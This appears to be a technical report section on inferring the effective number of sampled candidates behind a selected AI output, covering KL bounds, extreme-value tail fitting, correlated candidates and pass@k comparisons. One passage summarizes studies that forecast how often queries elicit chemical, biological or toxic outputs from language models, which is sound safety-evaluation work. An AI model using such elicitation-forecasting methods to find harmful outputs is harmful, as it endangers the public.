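For N = 100, the KL divergence is 3.62 nats. Each output from a system that selects the best of 100 draws therefore multiplies the odds of N = 100 against a single draw by a geometric average of e^3.62, or about 37.

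The KL divergence is almost 1 nat below ln N when N is large, because about 37% of winners fall outside the top 1/N of the null. A sampler that always returned a random answer from the top 1/N would have a divergence of exactly ln N. The formula N ≈ e^(KL + 1) − 1 recovers N from KL to within 1% when N is 10 or more. Researchers mostly compute KL from a known N instead, for instance to plot reward against the amount of optimization.

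### Why the KL formula is only an upper bound

Beirami and colleagues showed that this formula gives only an upper bound for a language model, which has a finite number of possible responses of limited length. Researchers had used it for years as if it were exact.

The paper's simplest example is a model with two equally likely responses, one better than the other. The best of N is the worse response only if all N draws are, which has probability 1/2^N. As N grows, the output distribution approaches one that always returns the better response, so its KL divergence from the base model approaches ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but stays below it. The formula gives 1.40 nats for N = 10 and 5.91 for N = 1,000. The same limit applies to a pass-or-fail test that the base model passes half the time, even if the model writes a different answer every time, as long as the selector breaks ties at random.

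The error depends on how likely the same response is to come up twice among the N candidates. Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula is too high by at most 2N(N − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely response. For N = 100, the error is therefore below 0.01 nats if δ is no more than about one in two million. Long answers can easily meet that condition, but short factual ones don't. In experiments with Google's Gemma 9B model, the formula already gave a result well above the true value at N of about 20 for prompts such as "What is the capital of France?"

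If the best response has base probability ε and Nε is much larger than 1, the error is at least about ln(Nε), which grows without limit as N increases. The true divergence can also stay nearly flat over a wide range of N. In one example with five possible responses, the best has a probability of one in 10,000 and the other four are equally likely. The divergence levels off early and rises again only when N reaches about 10,000 and the best response starts to appear. Over most of that range, one could infer very little about N from the KL divergence.

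Beirami and colleagues also propose an estimator that uses ε, the base model's probability of the returned response. It is a weighted average of two terms. The first is close to the old formula and has weight (1 − ε)^N, the probability that N draws would all miss that response. The second is close to ln(1/ε), the divergence of a system that always gives that response, and has the remaining weight. The estimate never exceeds the old formula, and its average closely follows the true divergence in their numerical examples. They conjecture, but did not prove, that its average is never below the true divergence, which held in tens of thousands of random trials.

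Researchers often compare alignment methods by the win rate or reward they achieve at a given KL divergence. Studies that used the formula for these comparisons overstated the divergence of best-of-N sampling a little, so its true trade-off is at least as good as they reported.

Mroueh and Nitsure later gave a more general explanation of the bound in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024). They write each reward as a function of an exponential variable, so the best reward is the same function of the largest of N exponentials. The KL divergence between the largest of N exponentials and a single one is exactly ln N − (N − 1)/N. Applying a function to two random variables never increases the divergence between their distributions, and leaves it unchanged if the function is one-to-one. The formula is therefore exact when no information is lost,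 and an upper bound when different exponential values lead to the same response. Mroueh extends the argument to all f-divergences, a family of measures that includes KL. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues study the KL divergence of soft best-of-N, a variant that picks partly at random, in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2026).

### Converting between the scales

The table assumes continuous scores and the same N for every output. If N varies, the measures can imply different values of N. In the earlier mixture of unselected outputs and winners of 100, the average T implied an N of about 2, but the win rate implies 2.9 and the average number of bits implies 12. "Bits" can also mean different things. The best of 100 has 6.6 bits of selection if the word means log2 N, 7.5 if it means average optimization power, and 5.2 if it means KL divergence.

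| N | log2 N | Average optimization power (bits) | Win rate against the base model | KL divergence (nats) | KL divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.44 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.16 | 66.7% | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 3.32 | 4.23 | 90.9% | 1.40 | 2.02 |
| 100 | 6.64 | 7.48 | 99.0% | 3.62 | 5.22 |
| 1,000 | 9.97 | 10.80 | 99.9% | 5.91 | 8.52 |

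## When the tail of the null must be estimated

The formulas so far assume the null distribution is known. In practice, an auditor has B reference samples, which are outputs drawn from the base model without selection and scored the same way as the suspect output. A few hundred samples are enough to estimate the middle of the null distribution well, but almost none fall in its upper tail, where the best output of a large search lands.

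The auditor can count how many references score higher than the output. This needs no assumption about the shape of F, but it can't measure an N much larger than B. To measure a larger N, the auditor can fit a curve to the highest reference scores and extend it, but the result can easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

### Counting the references that score higher

Suppose the output beats all B references. By the pooling argument used earlier for win rates, the best of N candidates does this with probability

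N/(N + B)

For N = 1 this probability is 1/(B + 1), so beating all of 19 references is enough to reject a single lucky draw at the 5% level. The auditor can also reject any N below B/19, because the probability is then below 5%. With 1,000 references, the lower bound on N is about 53. There is no upper bound, because the probability keeps rising towards 1 as N grows.

If at least one reference beats the winner, N also has an upper bound. The probability that at least one does is B/(N + B), which falls below 5% once N exceeds 19B. The same argument works for any number k of references that beat the winner. The k highest of the N + B draws are all references with probability B/(N + B) × (B − 1)/(N + B − 1) × ..., with k factors. The table gives the limits for 1,000 references, each at the 5% level.

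| References above the output | Lower limit for N | Upper limit for N |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53 | none |
| 1 | 26 | 19,000 |
| 10 | 4.7 | 350 |

An auditor who knew the null exactly and saw an output at the 99th percentile would get limits of 5.1 and 298. When ten references lie above the output, counting them is therefore nearly as good as knowing the null.

On average, B/(N + 1) of the B references score above the best of N candidates, so an average of ten above it takes about 10N references. If B equals N, the best candidate beats every reference half the time, and if B is a tenth of N, it does so 91% of the time. B therefore has to exceed the largest N the auditor hopes to measure, preferably by a wide margin.

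Collecting more outputs helps only up to a point. Suppose the auditor has m outputs for one prompt and compares them all with the same B references. The average share of references above an output estimates 1/(N + 1), and a short calculation gives the relative standard error of the resulting N as about

√(1/m + N/(2B))

More outputs shrink the first term but not the second, because every comparison relies on the same few top references. With 27 outputs, the error is about 20% when the null is known, 21% with 100N references, 30% with 10N, and over 70% with N. Estimating an N of 1,000 to within 30% would therefore take about 10,000 unselected answers to one prompt.

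### Three limit laws for the maximum

Estimating a tail probability beyond the highest reference requires a rule for how the tail continues, and extreme-value theory supplies one. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of N draws, suitably shifted and rescaled, approaches one of three distributions as N grows. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) matches each distribution to a type of tail. Tails that fall off exponentially or faster, like the normal distribution's, lead to the Gumbel distribution. Power-law tails lead to the Fréchet distribution, and scores with a maximum value, like those from a beta distribution, lead to the Weibull distribution.

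One example of each shows where the laws come from.

- **Exponential scores.** If a score exceeds x with probability e^(−x), the best of N minus ln N is at most z with probability (1 − e^(−z)/N)^N. This approaches exp(−e^(−z)), the Gumbel law.
- **Power-law scores.** If a score exceeds x with probability x^(−α), the best of N divided by N^(1/α) is at most z with probability (1 − z^(−α)/N)^N. This approaches exp(−z^(−α)), the Fréchet law.
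- **Uniform scores.** If scores are uniform between 0 and 1, the gap between the best of N and 1, multiplied by N, exceeds z with probability (1 − z/N)^N. This approaches e^(−z), the simplest case of the Weibull law.

The tail index, ξ, puts all three laws on one scale. It is zero for the Gumbel law, positive for the Fréchet law (1/α in the example) and negative for the Weibull law (−1 for uniform scores). It also determines how the best score grows with N. In the exponential example, doubling N adds a fixed amount to the typical best score. With a power law, doubling N multiplies the typical best score by 2^ξ, and with a ceiling, it multiplies the remaining gap by 2^ξ, which is then less than 1. An auditor who infers N from a score inverts this relationship, so the same increase in score can correspond to a small or an enormous increase in N, depending on ξ.

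*Empirically estimating the distribution of the loudest candidate from a gravitational-wave search* (Tenorio, Modafferi and colleagues, 2022) uses these laws to judge whether the strongest of many signal candidates is more than noise. But the laws are approximations for any finite N. *Parametric and nonparametric probability distribution estimators of sample maximum* (2021) proves that the error from fitting a limit law shrinks more slowly as the tail index gets closer to zero. *A semiparametric probability distribution estimator of sample maximums* (Moriyama, 2022) reports that an estimator that doesn't use the limit laws does better than fitting one when the data are light-tailed, and worse otherwise.

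### Fitting a generalized Pareto distribution

The auditor needs the tail probability of one particular score, and a related theorem is more convenient for that. The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, which *Web Scale on a Budget* (2026) uses to estimate how often an irrelevant document outscores the right one in a search engine, concerns the amounts by which scores exceed a high threshold. For essentially all continuous distributions, these excesses approach a generalized Pareto distribution as the threshold rises. An excess is then larger than y with probability

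(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ is a scale in the same units as the score. For ξ = 0 the formula becomes e^(−y/σ).

The fit takes five steps.

1. Score the B references and choose a threshold t, such as their 95th percentile.
2. Take the k references above t and subtract t from each score.
3. Find the ξ and σ that make these k excesses most probable.
4. Test whether the fitted curve matches the excesses, and repeat the fit at nearby thresholds to see whether ξ stays about the same.
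5. For an output with score x, compute p = (k/B) × (1 + ξ(x − t)/σ)^(−1/ξ), and use this p in the estimators for a known null.

As *Best-of-Tails* (2026) explains for a related estimator, a high threshold keeps the bias low but leaves only a few extreme scores, so the estimate is noisy. A lower threshold brings in more scores, but some come from the body of the distribution, where the tail formula doesn't hold.

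### How sensitive the implied N is

The table shows what three tail indices imply for an output five scale units above the threshold. There are 1,000 references, the threshold is at their 95th percentile, and σ is held fixed.

| Tail index | Share of excesses larger than five scale units | Tail probability p | Implied N (1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.001 | 0.00005 | 20,500 |
| 0 | 0.0067 | 0.00034 | 2,970 |
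| 0.2 | 0.031 | 0.0016 | 640 |

The implied N varies 32-fold across tail indices that are barely distinguishable with fifty excesses. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) gives the standard error of the estimated index as (1 + ξ)/√k, which is 0.14 for k = 50 and ξ near zero. The implied N varies this much even though the extrapolation is short. At ξ = 0, the output is a one-in-3,000 event, only three times rarer than the rarest output that 1,000 references would typically include.

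Fitting ξ and σ together reduces the spread somewhat, because a fit that overestimates one tends to underestimate the other. Allowing for this, the standard error of ln p at five scale units is about 9/√k when ξ is zero. With 50 excesses, this is a factor of 3.6 in N either way, the same as the uncertainty from chance when the auditor has one output and a known null. Using more outputs reduces the uncertainty from chance but not the error from the tail estimate they share. With 500 excesses the factor falls to 1.5, but getting that many above the 95th percentile takes 10,000 references.

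Zhou also calculates that detecting a difference of 0.10 between two tail indices with 80% power requires about 1,570 excesses from each distribution, or about 31,000 scored outputs from each when the threshold is the 95th percentile. Detecting a difference of 0.05 requires about 126,000 outputs from each.

Assuming a familiar distribution makes the estimate look much more precise. If the null is normal, a score 3 standard deviations above the mean has a tail probability of 0.00135, so the implied N is about 740. If the true standard deviation is 10% larger than the auditor thinks, the implied N is about 310, and if it is 10% smaller, about 2,300. The auditor can estimate the standard deviation to within about 10% from 50 references and to within about 2% from 1,000. With 1,000 references and a null that really is normal, the error in N is only about 25%.

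The assumption of normality is the weak point, because the evidence for it comes mostly from scores near the middle. Even two tails whose maxima both converge to the Gumbel law can give different estimates of N. Suppose the null is normal, but the auditor extends an exponential tail from the 95th percentile, with the correct average excess. The implied N is then about 510 instead of 740 for a score at 3 standard deviations, and 5,600 instead of 31,600 at 4. The estimates differ because a normal tail approaches ξ = 0 only in the limit, and near the 95th percentile it thins out roughly as if ξ were −0.2.

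### Whether language-model tails extrapolate

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They wanted to predict how dangerous the worst of many thousands of queries would be by evaluating far fewer. For each of 19 chemical and biological hazards, they generated 100,000 queries meant to elicit harmful information and measured each query's elicitation probability, q, which is the probability that the model produces a particular harmful output in response. The null here is a distribution over queries rather than over answers to one prompt, but the extrapolation problem is the same.

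Jones and colleagues convert q to the score −log(−log q) and take the ten highest scores in the evaluation set. They fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of queries above each score, then extend the line to higher scores. A straight line on this plot corresponds to an exponential tail, so the method sets the tail index to zero on the converted scale. They compare this method with a normal distribution fitted to all the converted scores.

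The first of two kinds of forecast tested uses evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The line's forecasts had an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude and were too low 34% of the time. The normal fit's forecasts had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and were too low 72% of the time.

The second forecast is closer to what is needed to calculate an implied N. It predicts the tail probability p, which is the share of queries that exceed a given elicitation probability, at thresholds so high that the evaluation set would be expected to contain less than one such query. The line's average error was 0.84 orders of magnitude with 100 queries and 0.76 with 1,000, so its estimates of p were typically wrong by a factor of six or seven. The normal fit's average error was 3.3 to 4.0 orders of magnitude, or a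 factor of 2,000 to 11,000. It erred mainly by making the tail too thin, so an auditor who trusted it would have overestimated N by about that much.

An error of a factor of six is respectable for an extrapolation of up to three orders of magnitude. Part of that error came from which queries happened to be in the evaluation set. Averaging the forecasts from 1,000 random evaluation sets cut the error to about 0.4 orders of magnitude (a factor of 2.5), but an auditor normally has only one set of references.

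Later tests have been less encouraging. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the straight-line forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, scoring each by the probability that the model's response begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast from a line fitted to 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low for the worst of 2,050. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies extreme-value theory to 7,725 queries, but it fits on 30% of them and forecasts the rest, so it extrapolates only about twofold.

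Schwarzer and Niekum divide the forecast error into three parts. The first is noise in the top few scores, whose distribution differs between models only in scale. The second is curvature, which makes forecasts too high if the tail is thinner than exponential and too low if it is fatter. The third arises when the references happen to miss a rare kind of case that scores high.

That last part is the most worrying for an audit, because more careful fitting cannot remove it. Suppose one answer in 1,000 uses a clever method that scores far above the others. A set of 200 references has an 82% chance of containing no such answer. The fitted tail then describes only ordinary answers, and it might give a clever one a tail probability of one in a million. The implied N would be a million, although a developer who picks the best of only 1,000 candidates has a 63% chance of getting a clever answer.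 Whenever a forecast of the top scores is too low, the estimated p is too small and N is too high, which makes developers look more selective than they are.

Jacobson and colleagues tested several estimators on reward-model scores. They drew a batch of responses to a prompt, fitted a distribution to the batch's scores, and used it to estimate the percentile of the batch's best response. They calculated the true percentile from separate responses to the same prompt. The tests covered 24 combinations of language model, reward model and prompt set, with 100 prompts per combination and 960 scored responses per prompt.

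For batches of 240, the winner's average tail probability should be 1/241, or 0.41%. The normal fit gave about 1.8% on average, which corresponds to an N of 55. These rewards have thinner upper tails than a normal distribution, whereas Jones's converted probabilities had fatter tails. An auditor who always assumes a normal null could therefore badly underestimate or overestimate N.

Jacobson's preferred estimator fits an exponential distribution to e^reward among the top half of the batch, so the fitted tail of the reward itself falls off much faster than an exponential. For batches of 240, it gave an average tail probability of about 0.27%, or an N of about 365. A generalized Pareto fit was less accurate at every batch size tested, probably because it has to estimate two parameters from a few scores.

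For batches of 60, even the best estimator was only slightly more accurate than ignoring the scores and always guessing 60/61. Its typical error was 1.42 percentage points after a correction for bias, compared with about 1.7 points for the constant guess. The distribution of scores in a batch is therefore only weak evidence of how extreme the batch's winner is, and an auditor needs references that are separate from the output.

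An auditor with many references can test the extrapolation before relying on it, by fitting the tail to a random tenth of them and predicting how many of the rest exceed various high scores. This would show errors from noise and curvature up to the highest score tested, but not beyond it. On four scores that Schwarzer and Niekum computed from real conversations, the tail began thinning faster near the very top, beyond the range of the samples they used to fit the line.

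### Capped and tied scores

Many scores have a maximum, such as a toxicity classifier's probability between 0 and 1, and a fit that ignores the maximum can be badly wrong. Zhou had four language models complete 30,000 prompts each and scored the completions with such a classifier. With the threshold at the 95th percentile, the estimated tail indices ranged from 0.91 to 1.21. A positive index describes a power law with no upper limit, which is impossible for a probability. For Mistral-Nemo, raising the threshold to the 99th percentile changed the estimate from 1.21 to −1.01, because many of the scores were clustered just below 1.

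Zhou then converted each score s to log(s/(1 − s)), which has no cap. At the 99th percentile, the four indices were now between −0.18 and 0, and the generalized Pareto distribution passed a goodness-of-fit test for every model. Counting would have given the same percentiles on both scales, because the conversion keeps the scores in the same order. Only the extrapolation depends on the scale, so an auditor who reports a fitted tail should also report the scale.

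Two papers deal with a cap in other ways. *Best-of-Tails* takes the gap between each reward and the maximum of 1 and estimates how fast small gaps become rare. *Web Scale on a Budget* uses similarity scores that can't exceed 1, so it rules out positive tail indices.

A fit to a small sample can pass a goodness-of-fit test even when the estimated tail index is inaccurate. In a pilot with 100 excesses, Zhou estimated tail indices of 0.69 for a model and 0.97 for the same model with noise added to its inputs, and both fits passed the test. With the full set of prompts, the estimates were 0.907 and 0.916, so the apparent difference was due to sampling error. For a second score, which measures how improbable the text is under another model, the test rejected the generalized Pareto distribution for every model, even though that score has no cap.

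If scores tie at the maximum, fitting the tail cannot help. Suppose 12 of 1,000 references have the top score, and so does the output. Taking 1.2% as the true share, the best of N reaches the top score with probability 1 − 0.988^N, which is 1.2% for a single draw, 70% for N = 100 and nearly 100% for N = 1,000. The auditor can conclude at the 5% level that N is at least 5, but cannot set an upper bound. More references would only make the 1.2% estimate more precise.

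Ties lower down matter less. In Jacobson's data, low numerical precision left only 6% to 40% of a prompt's rewards distinct, depending on the combination. Giving tied rewards their average rank lowered the average percentile of the best of N by at most 0.1 percentage points for N of 80 or more. A shift of that size is small compared with the 1% tail probability of a typical best of 100, but it would equal the 0.1% tail probability of a typical best of 1,000.

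Breaking ties at random keeps the false-alarm rate correct, because a single draw then has a uniform percentile. But when selection did happen, it makes the implied N too low, because selection doesn't raise the random part of the rank.

### Ranking within each prompt

All of these methods need references for the same prompt as the output, because pooling references across prompts can make an unselected answer look like the product of a larger search than a selected one. Suppose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and average 0 for a hard prompt and 2 for an easy one. The best of 100 answers to the hard prompt typically scores about 2.5. In a pool with half its references from each prompt, the tail probability of that score is 16%, so the implied N is about 6. An unselected answer to the easy prompt that scores 3 beats only 84% of answers to its own prompt, but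 its tail probability in the pool is 8%, so its implied N is about 12.

A pooled test of whether any selection happened can still have the right false-alarm rate if the outputs and references cover the same mix of prompts. But it loses power as the differences between prompts grow, because selection can only move an answer up within its own prompt's distribution.

Ranking within prompts looks expensive, since each prompt needs its own references. Fortunately, the errors in different prompts' references are independent, so they average out. With one output and B references for each of m prompts, the auditor ranks each output among its own references and averages the shares that score higher. If N is the same throughout, the relative standard error of N is about

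√((1 + N/B)/m)

For N = 100, an auditor who uses 100 prompts with 100 references each gets an error of 14%. Using 500 prompts with 20 references each lowers the error to 11% with the same total of 10,000 references. B, the number of references per prompt, can therefore be well below N as long as the total is well above N. If N varies between prompts, the average share estimates the average of 1/(N + 1), so the estimate of N is close to a harmonic mean, as it was with a known null.

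Data from other prompts can also improve the extrapolation. Jacobson and colleagues trained a regression on other prompts, for which they had many scored responses, to correct the errors in their tail fits. They used it to predict how much a second batch would improve on the best percentile so far. Training it on a different language model, reward model and prompt set increased its error by at most a tenth. For one of the three reward models, the uncorrected tail fit worked badly until they put all the rewards on a common scale. That model's rewards for the same prompt typically differed by less than 0.01, compared with 0.6 to 1 for the other two. Estimating the common scale took 20 responses for each of 50 prompts.

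## Effective N when candidates are correlated or were never drawn

Every estimator so far estimates the number of independent draws from the null. A developer who generates 300 slight variations on a few answers has searched less than one who draws 300 independent answers, and a model trained by reinforcement learning can give a very good answer at the first attempt, with no candidates to count. An observer can still estimate an effective N, the number of independent draws from the null that would give the same selection. One number is often enough for correlated candidates, but for trained models the effective N depends on how "the same selection" is defined. In one example below, three reasonable definitions give 10, 2,200 and 12,400.

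### Near-copies and the extremal index

Extreme-value theory has a standard measure of how much searching near-copies waste. It applies to stationary sequences, meaning series of scores whose statistical behaviour stays the same throughout. Let M be the highest of n dependent scores, each with the null distribution F. For many such sequences there is a number θ between 0 and 1 such that, for high x,

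P(M ≤ x) ≈ F(x)^(θn)

This θ is the extremal index, and the effective N is θn. The estimators for independent draws still work, but they estimate θn instead of n.

*Some variations on the extremal index* (Buriticá, Meyer and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which each score is the highest of three neighbouring values in a series of independent noise. One large noise value therefore produces three high scores in a row. The highest of 300 consecutive scores is the highest of 302 noise values. Since F, the distribution of a single score, is the cube of the noise distribution, those 302 values are equivalent to 302/3, or about 101, independent draws from F. The extremal index θ is 1/3 in this example, and 1/θ is usually the average number of high scores that arrive together.

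In a long search, effective N depends on whether high scores occur close together, which correlation alone doesn't guarantee. Suppose an optimizer keeps revising one answer, and each draft's score is 0.8 times the previous score plus fresh noise. If the noise is normal, the extremal index (the limiting ratio of effective N to N) is 1, so the correlation has no effect in very long searches. If the noise follows Student's t distribution, which has fatter tails, Buriticá and colleagues give an index of 1 − 0.8^α for the absolute values of the scores, where α is the number of degrees of freedom. That is 0.59 for α = 4 and 0.36 for α = 2. The index is lower because a fat-tailed score that passes a high threshold often passes it by a wide margin, so the next few drafts stay above it too. These are limiting values, and over a hundred drafts, correlated normal scores still have a lower average maximum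 than independent ones.

Candidates don't always come in a sequence. Lebedev (2020), in *Extremal Indices in the Series Scheme and their Applications*, extends the extremal index to collections with no natural order and a random size. There are two natural ways to define it for these collections. The two definitions usually agree, but Lebedev gives a case where their values differ. In other cases, the maximum grows faster than it would with independent draws, which corresponds to an index above 1.

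Dependence between candidates can help a search. For example, if two candidates always have percentiles u and 1 − u, the better one averages 75%, the same as the best of three independent draws. A developer who asks for deliberately different answers may get some of this benefit.

### A hundred answers from one outline

Now suppose a developer generates one outline at random and has the model write 100 answers from it. Each score is the sum of a part due to the outline and a part due to the writing. Both parts are normal with equal variance, so any two scores have a correlation of 0.5.

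When 100 answers share one outline, selection can improve only the writing. The best of 100 independent normal draws averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The writing has a standard deviation of √0.5, so the best answer averages √0.5 × 2.51 = 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The best of 16 independent answers, each from its own outline, would also average 1.77, so by this measure the effective N is 16.

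Independent answers to the same prompt don't reduce the effective N, however similar they look, because the null for that prompt already includes whatever all its answers have in common. A shared outline matters because a fresh draw from the null would have a new one.

The effective N grows roughly like the square root of the number of answers drawn from the same outline. A thousand answers are equivalent to about 56 independent ones, and 10,000 to about 187. As a share of the number drawn, the effective N falls towards zero, so the extremal index here is 0 and not useful for estimation.

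The effective N of 16 matches only the average best score. The standard deviation of the best score is 0.77, compared with 0.54 for the best of 16 independent draws, because a bad outline can spoil all 100 answers at once. These bad outcomes lower the win rate against the base model to about 92%, which implies an N between 11 and 12.

An observer with several outputs, each from its own outline, could detect that no single N fits, because the standard deviation of T = −ln u would be about 1.5 times its mean instead of equal to it. The observer couldn't tell why from this ratio alone, because the earlier mixtures of different Ns gave a similar one, about 1.7.

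### The effective number of templates

Astronomers have faced the same problem in searches for continuous gravitational waves, which spinning neutron stars should emit. They compare detector data with a large bank of templates, each representing the signal from a source with particular properties. Neighbouring templates use much of the same data, so their scores are correlated. Someone who ignores this correlation will expect too high a maximum from noise alone, set the detection threshold too high and perhaps miss a real signal. The usual remedy is to fit an effective number of templates, the N for which the best-of-N law most closely matches the observed maxima.

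Tenorio and colleagues tested this remedy on simulated noise. They scored 2.23 million templates, divided the scores into batches of 223 and recorded the highest in each batch. When they shuffled the scores first, so that neighbouring templates mostly landed in different batches, the fitted N was 218, close to the batch size of 223. When each batch covered one narrow band of frequencies, so that neighbours stayed together, no value of N fitted well.

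For this score, a larger N moves the distribution of the maximum upwards but leaves its width almost unchanged, while correlation changes the width as well, so adjusting N alone can't account for correlation. Tenorio and colleagues got a good fit with a Gumbel distribution by fitting its location and scale separately. The match between 218 and 223 therefore confirms the best-of-N law for scores with the correlation removed, but it isn't evidence that an effective N can correct the law when the correlation is still there.

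The Gumbel fit requires many maxima from comparable searches. For one bank of 250,000 highly correlated templates, Tenorio and colleagues got them by repeating the search at 600 other positions in the sky. The fitted distribution also doesn't include the number of candidates, so it is better suited to judging whether a maximum is surprising than to estimating N.

A single effective N is adequate when high scores come in small, separate clusters and the observer sees only the winner. It can fail for the same scores if the observer uses a runner-up. In the example with 300 scores and an extremal index of 1/3, the top three scores are usually copies of one noise value and the next three are copies of another. Johnson's estimator, applied to the fifth-best score, would average about 400, although the effective N is about 100 and the actual number is 300. In real data the copies would differ slightly,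 so the observer might not spot them. *Some aspects of extreme value theory under serial dependence* (2007) uses a time-series model to make the broader point that even the extremal index and the full distribution of cluster sizes often don't determine the distribution of other natural statistics.

### Policies that draw no candidates

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, and a user who asks for one answer gets one draw from the resulting distribution over answers, called a policy. There is no true N to recover, so an observer has to choose a property of the policy and find the N at which best-of-N sampling matches it.

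A policy that always returns a random member of the top 1% of the base model's answers averages the 99.5th percentile, so it beats a fresh base answer 99.5% of the time. Its odds of winning are 0.995/0.005, which gives an effective N of 199.

Matching the KL divergence gives a different effective N. The policy makes every answer in the top 1% exactly 100 times as likely as before, so its divergence from the base model is ln 100, or 4.61 nats. Best-of-N sampling reaches that divergence at N = 271.

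Matching the average of Yudkowsky's bits gives a third effective N. The tail probability p is uniform between 0 and 0.01, so −ln p averages ln 100 + 1 = 5.61. For best-of-N sampling, the average of −ln p is the harmonic number H_N, which matches ln 100 + 1 most closely at N = 152.

Matching the median percentile instead gives an effective N of 138. Matching the average score gives about 157 if the null is normal and 199 if it is uniform, so that definition also depends on the shape of the null.

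The definitions give different results because no best-of-N sampler behaves like this policy. The policy never returns an answer outside the top 1%, but with N = 199, about 13.5% of best-of-N winners fall outside it.

A more realistic policy can produce a far larger disagreement. Models are often trained to earn a high average reward while limiting the KL divergence from the base model. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* explains that the ideal solution multiplies each answer's base probability by e^(r/λ) and rescales, where r is the reward and a smaller λ means stronger optimization. Best-of-N sampling instead multiplies the base probability by N·u^(N−1), where u is the answer's reward percentile. The two agree exactly only if the reward is proportional to ln u, up to an added constant.

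Suppose instead that the reward is exponentially distributed under the base model, and λ is 10/9. Then −ln p is exponential with mean 10 under the trained policy. Half of the policy's answers are in the top 0.1% of the null, but 6.7% are below its median. The win rate is 10/11, which implies an N of only 10, because ordinary answers lower the win rate and extraordinary answers raise it little more than good ones do. The bits imply an N of about 12,400 because they keep increasing as answers become more extreme.

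| Policy | N from win rate | N from KL divergence of whole responses | N from bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random member of the top 1% | 199 | 271 | 152 |
| Ideal solution for an exponential reward, λ = 10/9 | 10 | 2,200 | 12,400 |
| Ordinary answers, all in a spelling the base model rarely uses | 1 | 2,717 | 1 |

No fixed factor converts one column into another, and even their order by size changes between rows. An effective N for a trained policy therefore means little unless the matched property is stated. The win rate is the natural choice for measuring how reliably the policy beats the base model, and bits are better for measuring how far into the tail its answers typically reach.

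### Why whole-response KL overstates selection

In the last row of the table, the KL divergence measures something other than selection. Suppose the base model uses British spelling in one answer out of 1,000, the trained policy always uses it, and the score ignores spelling. The policy's scores have the same distribution as the base model's, so there has been no selection on the score. But the policy's KL divergence from the base model is ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, which best-of-N sampling would need 2,717 candidates to reach.

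The rule that makes the KL formula for best-of-N sampling an upper bound, known as the data-processing inequality, covers all such cases. Because the score is a function of the response, the divergence between scores can't exceed the divergence between responses. The difference has an exact form:

KL of responses = KL of scores + average KL among responses with the same score

The second term is never negative. It is zero for best-of-N sampling without ties, which changes how often each score appears but not the relative probabilities of responses with equal scores. Training can make the term large by changing length, formatting or recurring phrases, and even a policy trained to imitate best-of-N sampling can change in these ways.

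The two terms add, so the error in N multiplies. If the top-1% policy also switched to British spelling, and spelling were unrelated to the score, its divergence would be 4.6 + 6.9 = 11.5 nats. The formula would then imply an N of about 272,000 instead of 271. An observer who wants to measure selection on a score should calculate the divergence between the two models' score distributions. This requires scored samples from both models, but not the probabilities of whole responses.

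### Counting tries on right-or-wrong tasks

If an answer is simply right or wrong, there is a more direct comparison. In the rest of this section, p is the base model's success rate on a problem and q is the trained model's. The chance that at least one of k independent base answers is correct is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

This is also the success rate of best-of-k sampling with a perfect checker. Setting it equal to q gives the number of base tries that one try from the trained model is worth:

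k = ln(1 − q) / ln(1 − p)

If the base model succeeds 5% of the time and the trained model 40%, then k is about 10.

The estimate is unreliable when the base model rarely succeeds. With one success in 128 tries, the 95% confidence interval for the base success rate p runs from 0.02% to 4.3%, so a trained success rate of 40% could correspond to anywhere from about 12 to 2,600 base tries. If the trained model never fails, the equivalent number of base tries, k, is infinite.

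Correct answers reached by luck also distort k. If half of the base model's 5% were lucky guesses, its rate of genuine solutions would be 2.5%. If the trained model's 40% were all genuine, counting only genuine solutions would raise k from 10 to 20.

### Comparing trained models with repeated tries

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used pass@k to test whether reinforcement learning teaches models to solve new problems. The models were trained with verifiable rewards, meaning that a program checks each answer and rewards the correct ones. The trained models solved more problems than the base models with one try (k = 1), but with tens or hundreds of tries the base models caught up and usually overtook them in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning.

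One training run shows the pattern clearly. The base model was Qwen2.5-7B, and the test set contained 821 difficult mathematics problems.

| Model | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 training steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the first-try success rate, but the share of problems solved within 256 tries (pass@256) fell by five points. Yue and colleagues also compared six training algorithms at an early stage. The models trained with them all had first-try success rates more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. With repeated tries on 30 competition problems, another trained model solved 19, while its base model solved those 19 and four more.

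They concluded from these results that current training mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. In this report's terms, training acts like a fairly modest amount of selection from the base model.

### How averaging distorts k

Estimating that amount by putting average success rates into the formula for k is misleading. The base model's average success rate is 10.2% with one try and 69.1% with 256, and the formula gives a k of 11 for those averages, where the true value is 256. The k of 3.1 that it gives for 10.2% and 28.3% has the same problem.

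Suppose the base model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 0.1% of the time, an average of about 25%. With ten tries, the success rates rise to 99.9% and 1%, an average of about 50%. From these two averages, the formula gives a k of 2.4 instead of 10, because it doesn't account for the many tries on the easy problem that come after it has already been solved.

If every problem gets the same k but success rates differ between problems, applying the formula to averages always gives a k that is too small.

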